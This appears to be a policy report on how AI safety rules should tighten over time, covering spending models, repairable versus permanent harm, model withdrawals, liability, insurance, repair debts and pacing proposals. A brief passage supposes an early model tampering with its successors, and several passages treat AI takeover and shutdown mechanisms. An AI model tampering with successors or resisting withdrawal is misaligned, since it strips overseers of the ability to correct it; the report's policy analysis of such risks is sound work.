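People who already consume a lot gain little from consuming more, but they lose a great deal if they die. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, turns this into a rule for spending:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income society spends on reducing the risk, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

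V rises as people get richer. Under a standard assumption about welfare that Jones uses, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption today and would be worth 13 times if consumption doubled. With everything else unchanged, spending on safety should then rise from 1.8 to about 3.8 percent of income. (The second figure is this report's calculation.)

The same logic leads to an extreme case of rules tightening over time in the Jones model, which *'The AI Dilemma'* explains. In that model, society uses a risky AI freely until the day it switches the AI off.

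Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation produces a smoother path. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years to just under 0.2 percent, while the planner gives up no consumption for safety. After that, society is rich enough to start giving some up. By this report's calculation from their formulas, the share of potential consumption that society keeps eventually falls by 1.2 percent a year, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. Humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever is about 65 percent.

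In the model, faster progress raises the chance of survival. A sudden leap of ten years in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, by skipping ten years of hazard at just over 0.1 percent a year. People would also become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Stopping progress altogether would make catastrophe certain, because society would stay at the same dangerous level forever.

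The result depends on which kinds of progress speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time alone, regardless of progress in other technology. In that case, speeding up other technology can make catastrophe certain when there would otherwise have been a good chance of survival. Proposals to slow AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up assume something close to this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy responds well to risk, and they say their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Even with the best policy, catastrophe is certain in the long run if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, because the hazard then falls too slowly.

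The larger problem for AI rules is that incomes grow slowly. At 2 percent annual growth, income rises by only 3 percent in 18 months, and the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.2 times annual consumption. AI could raise incomes much faster, but only after people deploy it.

By Jones's estimates, Americans also seem rich enough already to spend heavily on reducing extinction risk. If the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent and spending could remove up to half of it, the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of income a year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 percent. In a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is small or spending hardly reduces it. If the danger is five years away instead of ten, the best share rises from 15.8 to 16.9 percent.

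### When early failures are easier to correct

Suppose hospitals first use AI agents for paperwork and later let them make more and more treatment decisions. The residual share of the harm then rises steadily from 5 to 60 percent over ten years. As in the earlier example of partly permanent harm, the price of permanent harm starts at 100 and rises by 5 percent a year, while repair costs 30 per unit. The benefits of deployment stay constant. The figures are this report's own.

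| Year | Residual share | Price of risk | Permitted risk per year | Permanent harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 34 | 3.8% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 33% | 62 | 2.1% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 60% | 111 | 1.1% | 0.69% |

The price more than triples, whereas it rose by about 30 percent when the residual share stayed at 20 percent. Permitted risk falls by 70 percent, but permanent harm still rises because the residual share grows faster than the rules tighten. Over the decade, the country permits a total risk of 21.9 percent, of which 5.9 percentage points are permanent. A constant limit that caused the same permanent harm would allow only 18.3 percent, so tightening the rules lets the country permit a fifth more risk.

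This effect would be weaker if the benefits of deployment grew over time. With these values, if benefits grew faster than about 12 percent a year, the permitted risk would end higher than it started. However, the rules would still be tightening if we measure strictness by the benefit given up.

The argument for tightening rules over time does not cover every early harm. A leaked record or a published model is permanent from the first day, so a regulator has no reason to be more tolerant of it early on. An early model could also do lasting damage by tampering with its successors. Finally, harms may become easier to repair over time, which would favour strict early rules instead.

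The residual share may also rise suddenly. Suppose it rose from 5 to 60 percent overnight, soon after the start, and the regulator didn't notice. The rules would still permit a risk of 3.8 percent a year, but the risk of permanent harm would be twelve times as high, rising from 0.19 to 2.3 percent a year. A gradual schedule is safe only if the ability to correct harm declines gradually or the regulator can foresee a sudden drop.

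### Waiting for evidence

In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models, was premature. Ball thought that if lawmakers waited until the danger was clearer, they could write rules that fitted it, and the federal government would probably act instead of a single state. California's governor vetoed the bill after several rounds of changes, according to Lawfare.

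According to Ball, people who feared that waiting would make it too late to act had to believe that models would leap from harmless to catastrophic, that they would be out of control, and that governments would do nothing during the 6 to 18 months this took. Ball thought the leap was plausible but doubted the other two. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, and companies such as Meta would be unlikely to publish a model they knew to be catastrophic.

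*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that governments can systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. It points to earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for evidence-based policy helped play down the harm.

Ball became more willing to regulate as the evidence changed. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had shown how quickly capabilities would grow. The model came out about a month after SB 1047 was last amended. Ball later supported SB 53, a successor that does somewhat less. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were discussing how to write such laws, and argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

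Ball still worried about locking in the wrong rules. For example, nobody knew whether future systems would keep learning after their release. If they did, regulators would face quite different risks and might learn little from a pre-release test about the system people were using a year later. Ball made an exception for dangers that are already well understood. A large enough quantum computer could break today's encryption, for instance, so governments are right to prepare replacements in advance.

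SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act now require large developers to document their assessments of catastrophic risk and any safeguards they use. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball still opposed detailed safety standards but expected that independent checks on developers' claims would become appropriate within a year or two. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

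The prediction that governments would react has proved fairly accurate. The US government forced the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an administration that had reluctantly accepted a role in supervising frontier releases after seeing what Claude Mythos could do. The suspension was quick but ineffective, since it did not keep the exploit from anyone.

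Ball's confidence that developers would control their models now looks less justified. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release, but Persuasion (2026) reports that unauthorised users got access to it within weeks. The summer's containment failures also weaken Ball's case. Just Security notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model's weights in January 2025, after which the model could no longer be recalled. None of these events was a catastrophe, so lawmakers have some of the evidence Ball wanted while they can still act on it. They may not get such evidence in time if a model's first serious failure is permanent.

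### Tightening before an unknown date

A regulator who starts with loose rules must tighten them before companies reach a stage where nobody can correct the harm. Nobody knows when that stage will begin, and people may not recognise it at first.

Suppose society loses one unit of benefit for every month that strict rules are in force before the stage begins, and nine units for every month that loose rules remain after it begins. The regulator should then tighten the rules once the chance that the stage has begun reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, because at that point the expected losses from strict and loose rules are equal.

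Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. Suppose, for illustration, that the uncorrectable stage is equally likely to begin at any time in those four years. If tightening the rules late is nine times as bad as tightening them early, they should tighten after about five months, 19 months before the average date. If it is 99 times as bad, they should tighten after two weeks. A takeover would probably be far worse than that, so rules on takeover risk that tighten over time would have to become strict almost immediately.

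Reliable warning signs would allow rules to tighten later, but the regulator needs time to act on them. If it takes a year to pass a law and hire inspectors, the decision has to come a year before the rules take effect. In the Project's full-speed scenario, the dangerous period lasts only 18 months.

A government can pass a law now that starts loose and tightens later, instead of waiting to legislate. California and New York have moved from no rules to requiring disclosure, and Ball expects independent checks to follow, but each further step needs a new political decision. The AI Futures Project warns that a plan to start late may never be carried out. The government may change its mind, or companies may pass even more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have passed the first.

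The Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but they all want to try moderate rules now, such as a requirement to spend 5 to 20 percent of computing power on safety research, so that regulators learn how to enforce stricter ones. Looser early rules also reduce the danger Bostrom describes, that people will lose patience with a pause that starts too soon.

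A schedule announced in advance can tighten when models reach a certain capability, as some companies' policies do, or in response to test results, rather than on fixed dates. In one scenario of Bostrom's model, periodic safety tests lengthen the average wait before launch from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly.

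Announcing stricter rules in advance can also encourage companies to release models sooner. A developer that expects a ban on publishing powerful models next year has a reason to publish this year. A regulator can announce that rules on errors in hospital files will tighten gradually, but limits on publishing dangerous models should be strict from the day they are announced.

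## Can a promise of later repair be relied on?

If a regulator permits more harm now because people can repair it later, somebody has to carry out the repair. That may not happen even when everyone knows how to do it. By the time someone discovers a fault, hospitals may depend on the system, or the company that should pay for the repair may be bankrupt.

### Easy to change early, hard to change late

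In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design manufacturers could easily have changed in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

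Collingridge doubted that better prediction would help, and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes can be found and corrected quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that this means keeping fixed costs low, so that a wrong choice wastes little money. It also means keeping several alternatives available and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

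This flexibility costs money, and Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody can tell early on how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that the advice works only where people can at least partly predict harm, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

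Companies have already withdrawn AI models, so some of the disruption this causes can be measured. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, and many businesses lost access without warning. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that a medical research team in India that had planned to test it simply went back to an older Anthropic model.

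The Pentagon needed more than six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, the first AI model approved for classified military networks. In March 2026 it gave staff and contractors six months to phase Claude out, because Anthropic would not allow the model to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The case shows how long it can take to replace an established system, although it arose from a dispute with a supplier rather than a safety recall. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official on the leadership's shock at realising it might depend on one software provider with no alternative.

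Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor who estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed the switch, while others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that it has since stopped using Anthropic's products. Military certification is unusually strict, so other organisations could probably switch faster.

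Ordinary users can delay a withdrawal too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back within days after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of the posts. About 13 percent described dependence on the model, for instance at work, and 27 percent emotional attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about typical users. But OpenAI (2026) confirmed that some paying customers had asked for more time to move their work. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

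Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI had described less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. The people most affected by this kind of harm may therefore be the ones who most oppose correcting it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) warns that companies may keep older models with known weaknesses to avoid a backlash. From September 2025, OpenAI partly got around this problem by letting ChatGPT switch sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

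### When the regulator no longer wants to keep its promise

A regulator that acts entirely in the public interest may also decide not to withdraw an AI system after promising to do so. Suppose that hospitals plan to use a system for four years. The system brings $1 billion in benefits a year, but there is a 40 percent chance that it has a flaw that does $3 billion of damage a year. The flaw would become obvious after one year. The regulator approves the system and promises to withdraw it if the flaw appears.

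| | Withdrawal costs $1 billion | Withdrawal costs $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Further loss if the regulator keeps a flawed system | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Better choice after one year | Withdraw | Keep |
| Expected value of approving the system | $1.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |

If the system is still easy to withdraw after a year, the regulator keeps its promise and approval was a good decision. But if hospitals have dismissed their clerks and rebuilt their work around the system, withdrawing it would do more harm than the flaw, so the regulator leaves it in use and should not have approved it.

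Economists call such a promise *time-inconsistent*, meaning it is part of the best plan when the regulator makes it but not when the time comes to keep it. A law that forced the regulator to withdraw the system anyway would lower the expected value of approval to −$1.2 billion if the cost had already risen to $7 billion.

A credible threat of withdrawal can help earlier, while hospitals are still deciding how much to depend on the system. Suppose they could spend $0.5 billion to keep trained clerks and the old software, which would hold the cost of withdrawal at $1 billion. If hospitals pay for the withdrawal and expect the regulator to carry it out, this reserve saves them $2.4 billion on average. If they expect the regulator to give in, the reserve is a waste of money. But once most hospitals have gone without the reserve, the regulator has good reason to give in.

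The regulator can avoid this trap by turning Collingridge's advice into a rule that requires the reserve before the system is approved. This leaves an expected value of $0.7 billion.

The Pentagon's phase-out shows how pressure to relax a withdrawal arises. *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer allowed exemptions for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", and that a contracts lawyer expected a flurry of requests. Such exemptions favour the users who have made themselves most dependent on the tools. If the tools had been withdrawn because of a dangerous fault, that fault might also have done the most damage in these users' work.

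### A company that cannot pay for the harm

A company that could never pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to prevent or repair that harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who could cause an accident with a liability of $100,000. That person can lose only $30,000.

Suppose an AI company has assets of $1 billion and could cause harm of $10 billion. A precaution costs $0.3 billion and cuts the chance of harm from 15 to 5 percent. It prevents $1 billion of harm on average, so society should want it. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution lowers its own expected loss by only $0.1 billion and isn't worth buying. It would be worth buying only if the company had assets of more than $3 billion.

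Shavell finds that the incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution would then remove the company's whole expected liability of $0.15 billion. This saving is still less than the precaution's cost, but assets of just over $2 billion would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the company.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to repair. Suppose the company has $1 billion and discovers a fault that will do $10 billion of damage unless it spends $0.9 billion on repair. If it pays, it has $0.1 billion left. If it does nothing and there is a 15 percent chance that nobody traces the damage back to it, it keeps $0.15 billion on average. It therefore does better by keeping quiet, even though it could afford the repair.

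*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) considers reasons for regulating safety directly, including that some companies cannot pay for the harm they cause and some may never be sued. The choice between liability and regulation also depends on administrative costs and on whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk. A regulator could order the $0.3 billion precaution only if it knew that the precaution existed and worked. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally best, because each makes up for some of the other's failures.

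### Insurance, deposits and the state

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take the precaution. If the company had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $1.5 billion without the precaution and $0.5 billion with it. The $1 billion saving would be more than three times the cost of the precaution.

But this works only if the insurer can check what the company does. Otherwise, the premium is the same however careful the company is, and in Shavell's 1986 model a fully insured company takes no care. An insurer can see whether a building has sprinklers, but it would find it much harder to judge whether an AI developer has trained a model safely, when even specialists disagree widely about the risk.

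Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets may work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful companies are. The requirement keeps out companies with the least to lose without weakening the others' incentive to take care. But it also excludes some companies whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement in the model is always lower than the full harm.

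A repair deposit goes further, because the company can't spend the money or pay it out to shareholders. If the owners of the company in the example had to place $4 billion with an independent trustee, the precaution would save them $0.4 billion on average and they would buy it. The money would also remain available if the company failed. But it would cover only 40 percent of the harm, so a deposit can't replace insurance where full compensation matters.

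Some possible harms are too large for any insurer to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments already bear these risks, since they cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help disaster victims. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to pay the government a fee for each large training run in return for coverage. US nuclear operators have paid for similar protection, but their fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee.

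Trout's fees would instead follow the estimated risk. The government would regularly survey experts, including developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if most of the others do too. Developers would still gain by understating their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when it set that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

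A government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, as Trout notes. The fee might still make developers more careful beforehand.

### When expected repair weakens prevention

Expecting to repair harm later can also increase the harm. Climate policy already depends heavily on later repair. *Operationalizing the net negative carbon economy* (Bednar, Obersteiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C in which the world exceeds its carbon budget by about nine years' worth of emissions and removes the excess later.

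Discounting makes it attractive to delay repair. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide always costs $200, a company that plans to remove it in 30 years needs to set aside only about $45 today at 5 percent interest. It therefore has little reason to spend $100 on preventing the emission. In the 1.5°C scenarios that Bednar and colleagues modelled, more capacity to capture carbon dioxide from the air led to a larger overshoot. Emitting now and removing later is sensible only if the removal happens.

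Bednar and colleagues propose treating the excess as a debt. A company that emits beyond the budget would take on a *carbon removal obligation*, a duty to remove the same amount by an agreed date, and would pay interest until then. In the example, 5 percent interest on $200 comes to $10 a year. Thirty years of those payments are worth $155 today. Adding the $45 brings the total to $200, so the company no longer gains by waiting. The researchers prove that delaying has no advantage when the interest rate on the debt equals the market rate.

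Interest also reverses the effect of cheap removal. With interest, the scenarios with the most removal capacity have the smallest overshoot, because companies use removal early to offset emissions they cannot avoid. The table compares 1.5°C scenarios with and without interest, including only those in which interest reduced the overshoot by at least 30 percent.

| | Without interest | With interest |
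|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, in years of 2019 emissions | 11 | 7 |
| Total discounted cost of cutting and removing emissions, share of world output | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Highest cost in any year, share of world output | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The scheme depends on companies paying their debts decades later. Under the proposal, a central bank would issue the debt to commercial banks, which would pass it on to companies and charge the riskier ones more. If a company went bankrupt, its bank would have to arrange the carbon removal. Even so, Bednar and colleagues warn that companies may delay, hoping governments will soften their targets, and then lobby to have the debt cancelled. The companies least able to pay have the strongest reason to delay and lobby.

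A government could instead collect the money in advance and save it in a public fund. But at its peak such a fund would be worth about a year of world output, and a government in a crisis would be tempted to spend it. Regulators may also collect too little, as they have for dismantling nuclear power stations. Neither design guarantees that removal will work. Bednar told Grist that the early years would have to depend on trust, and that lenders would restrict the debt if the technology failed to appear.

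### A repair debt for AI

Wrong entries in medical records are among the easiest AI harms to treat as a debt. A company that deploys agents in hospitals would owe a correction for every error they make, so it would first have to estimate the number of errors. Suppose the agents make ten million entries and auditors find 100 errors in a random sample of 10,000. The total is probably between 80,000 and 120,000. At the earlier price of $300 per correction, the company owes about $30 million.

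The interest has to reflect the damage that errors do while they remain uncorrected. Each error in the earlier example does $100 of damage a year, and 20 percent of errors disappear by themselves each year. If the company pays only the market rate of 5 percent on the $300 repair cost, an uncorrected error costs it $15 a year. The expected payments are worth $60 today, so it will never spend $300 on a correction. If it pays $100 a year, the expected payments are worth $400 and it will correct the error at once. By this report's calculation, the right annual interest rate is 33 percent of the repair cost, far above the market rate.

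A guarantor would have to pay for repairs if the company failed. The guarantor should hold enough money to cover many failures at once, because one flaw in a widely copied model could make every debt fall due in the same month. The money would also be useless without enough clerks to carry out the repairs.

A repair debt scheme cannot cover leaked records, because the harm is permanent. A company can owe compensation for a leak, but calling the payment a repair debt would suggest that the harm can be undone.

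### How much credit to give

A regulator can allow for broken promises by counting part of the repairable harm as permanent. In the earlier example, the price of risk started at 100 for the 20 percent of harm that was permanent and was 30 for the rest, which clerks repaired, so the combined price started at 44. If there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone carries out the repair, the expected permanent share rises to 60 percent and the combined price should start at 72.

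The table shows how this changes the schedule. As before, the price of permanent harm rises by 5 percent a year, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Chance that the repair happens | Price of risk at the start | Price after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 44 | 57 |
| 50% throughout | 72 | 111 |
| Rises from 50% to 100% | 72 | 57 |
| Falls from 100% to 50% | 44 | 111 |

The rules should be strictest at first if repair becomes more reliable as companies build up deposits and train staff, but they should tighten over time if growing dependence on the AI system makes repair less reliable. A regulator that does not know which will happen has a good reason to start strict. It can relax the rules later if the promise of repair proves reliable, but tightening them later would mean restricting a system people may already depend on.

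A deployer deserves credit for future repair when it has shown that the repair works at the scale that might be needed. A hospital could plant known errors in test copies of its files and see how many the clerks find and correct by a deadline. It could also switch off its AI agents for a day to check that it can still treat patients. These drills would answer part of Croy's objection because they measure in advance what correction requires.

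The money for repair should be outside the company's control, and the company should lose at least as much from delay as the people harmed do. The regulator should give credit only for as much harm as the available staff could repair if every copy of a model failed at once. If a company meets only some of these conditions, the regulator can give partial credit by using a lower chance of repair in the calculation. For leaked records, published weights and an AI takeover, the chance of repair is zero, whatever the company has promised or deposited.

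## How can a schedule be written into rules?

Regulators can write a schedule into law in at least five ways. They can limit the risk in each month, limit the total risk over many years, restrict models that reach a certain level of ability, limit how fast companies expand, or set dates on which new duties begin. Inspectors have to measure something different in each case, and the consequences of a wrong estimate also differ.

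| Form of rule | What inspectors must measure | What varies if the estimates were wrong | Can correction free up room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per period | Risk in each period | The dates of new models | Only by lowering the current risk |
| Cumulative budget | Risk in every period, added up | The date when the budget runs out | Only if corrected harm no longer counts |
| Capability threshold | What each model can do | The risk from permitted models | There is no budget to refill, but better safeguards can lift a restriction |
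| Speed limit | The size of a deployment, or the time since a model's training | The size of the deployment if the limit adjusts, otherwise the risk | Only if a company that withdraws a system may expand again |
| Fixed legal dates | The calendar | The risk | No |

### A ceiling with a deadline

A monthly ceiling limits the total risk only loosely. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling of 0.0492 a month guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe over 30 months stays below 77.2 percent. The policy that leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe does much better because it reaches the ceiling only at the end.

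Gan's regulator also promises that no model will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot catch up. Development can therefore take up to 30 months instead of 18. Companies can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

To bring the final model under the ceiling, researchers have to halve its hazard nearly six times. If companies gave all their computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and all of them would take 17.2 months. If research were half as productive, they would take 34 months, and no rule could bring the model under the ceiling within 30 months. Thirty months could be enough only if productivity were at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value. Even that is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the model.

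One of Gan's rules works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. For the first 12 months, companies put all their computing power into safety research and stop advancing capability. They then follow the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The rule requires more knowledge than the 0.57 calculation assumes, because at full pace the last advance adds as much hazard as the model itself. Researchers therefore have to cut the final hazard by a factor of about 115 instead of 57.

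Under this guarantee, customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator who could rule out research productivity below the assumed value could choose a milder version, which starts with 7.5 months of safety research and in which customers lose 4.1 percent. Gan's results do not show whether any rule would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69. If half of early safety knowledge lost its value as models advanced, the year-long version would also need research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

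If research is less productive than expected, a ceiling keeps the risk down by slowing development. In Gan's simulations, companies that obey the ceiling fall a year behind at the assumed productivity, 25 months behind at half of it and 52 months behind at a quarter. Under rules that fix how companies divide their computing power, new models arrive on the same dates however the research goes, but society bears more risk if it goes badly. Gan compares this with the choice between taxing pollution and limiting its quantity, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. A limit fixes the amount of pollution but leaves the cost uncertain, whereas companies facing a tax know what they will pay per tonne but may pollute more or less than expected.

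### A total that runs out

A cumulative hazard budget of 0.10 would limit the probability of catastrophe to about 9.5 percent. By this report's calculation, companies operating at Gan's ceiling would use up the budget in two months. The policy that leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe would fit within the budget, because its cumulative hazard is 0.083.

The regulator must act before the budget runs out, because models already in use keep adding risk. If a widely used model carries a hazard of 0.02 a month and customers need three months to replace it, the regulator must order the replacement while the budget still has at least 0.06 left. If customers needed six months, about as long as the Pentagon allowed for replacing Claude, the replacement period alone could use 0.12, more than the whole budget. A cumulative budget therefore works much better if people can withdraw systems quickly.

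### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Companies often know more about their systems than regulators do. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines which rule works best when the regulator does not know how large this gap is. In the model, a firm decides how far to expand a technology that may be good or harmful. Both sides learn about the technology by using it and by waiting, but the firm may learn more. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society, because it gains more if the technology is good or loses less if it is harmful. The regulator can tax the firm, limit its expansion of the technology, or do both.

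Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adjustable limit on how far a firm can expand a technology gives the best worst-case guarantee. At each date, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. Below that limit, the firm can choose any level without paying a tax. The regulator revises the limit as new evidence arrives.

An invented example shows why the firm needs no further control. Suppose society and the firm each gain 10 from an expansion if the technology is good, but society loses 30 and the firm loses 10 if it is harmful. Society should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 25 percent, while the firm will continue until it exceeds 50 percent. If the firm stops before it reaches the limit, its private tests must have raised its estimate of that chance above 50 percent, so society would want it to stop too. On average, the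 result is never worse than if the regulator had run the technology itself. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

The adjustable limit is also the only one of the rules with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. This would avoid the problem of a regulator promising to withdraw a flawed system and later preferring to keep it.

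But the firm in the model can never scale the technology back, so the result fits a model with published weights better than a chatbot that its developer can replace in a day. Because deployment can't shrink, the limit can only rise or stay where it is, so the rules are strictest at the start if strictness is measured by the size of deployment. The regulator must also be able to observe how far the firm has expanded. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

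### Existing rules as schedules

The leading companies' safety frameworks require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's framework required them for models with certain abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and committed the company to pausing development if it could not put them in place. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set "critical capability levels" based on the abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

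OpenAI's framework can also loosen. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company updated it in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Such a release would add to society's total risk, so under a cumulative budget it would be a reason for stricter rules.

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on fixed dates. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay allows more risk in the meantime, but legislators did not have to allow less risk later to make up for it. The Act also uses a computing threshold, and *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* notes that developers of general-purpose models face stricter requirements if they use more than 10²⁵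 operations in training.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The 30-day limit applies to each model separately and does not increase over time. Congress is also considering the Frontier Act, which would base audits on a company's revenue and resources and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. It contains no schedule but could make correction more reliable.

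*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Its speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

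A fixed wait restricts companies more as progress speeds up. If a much stronger model appears once a year, a 75-day wait covers a fifth of the time between models. If one appears every two months, the wait is longer than the whole gap. But companies can keep using their previous model during the wait, so research slows without stopping. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

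Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the company kept the wait at 14 days throughout, the two delays in Lifland's model would be about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. If six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add only 84 days even if each one stopped all progress.

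Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. But the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so the value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time.

| Rule or proposal | Tightens with time? | Tightens with capability? | Counts cumulative risk? |
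|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks of 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes, on two dates | No | No |
| EU threshold for general-purpose models | No | Indirectly, through training computation | No |
| US access before release | No | Covers only the most capable models | No |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | If an agency lengthens it | Covers only much stronger models | No |
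| Anthropic's 14-day wait | If the company lengthens it | Covers only models that advance the frontier | No |

None of these rules accounts for the combined risk across companies and years. Suppose a regulator sets a capability threshold so that each permitted model carries a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe a year. If ten companies each run one such model for five years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 5 percent, even if every company obeys the rules.

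### Nobody can read the risk off a meter

Rules work best when inspectors can see what the rules limit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares a limit on self-improving AI with arms control. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering customers' questions.

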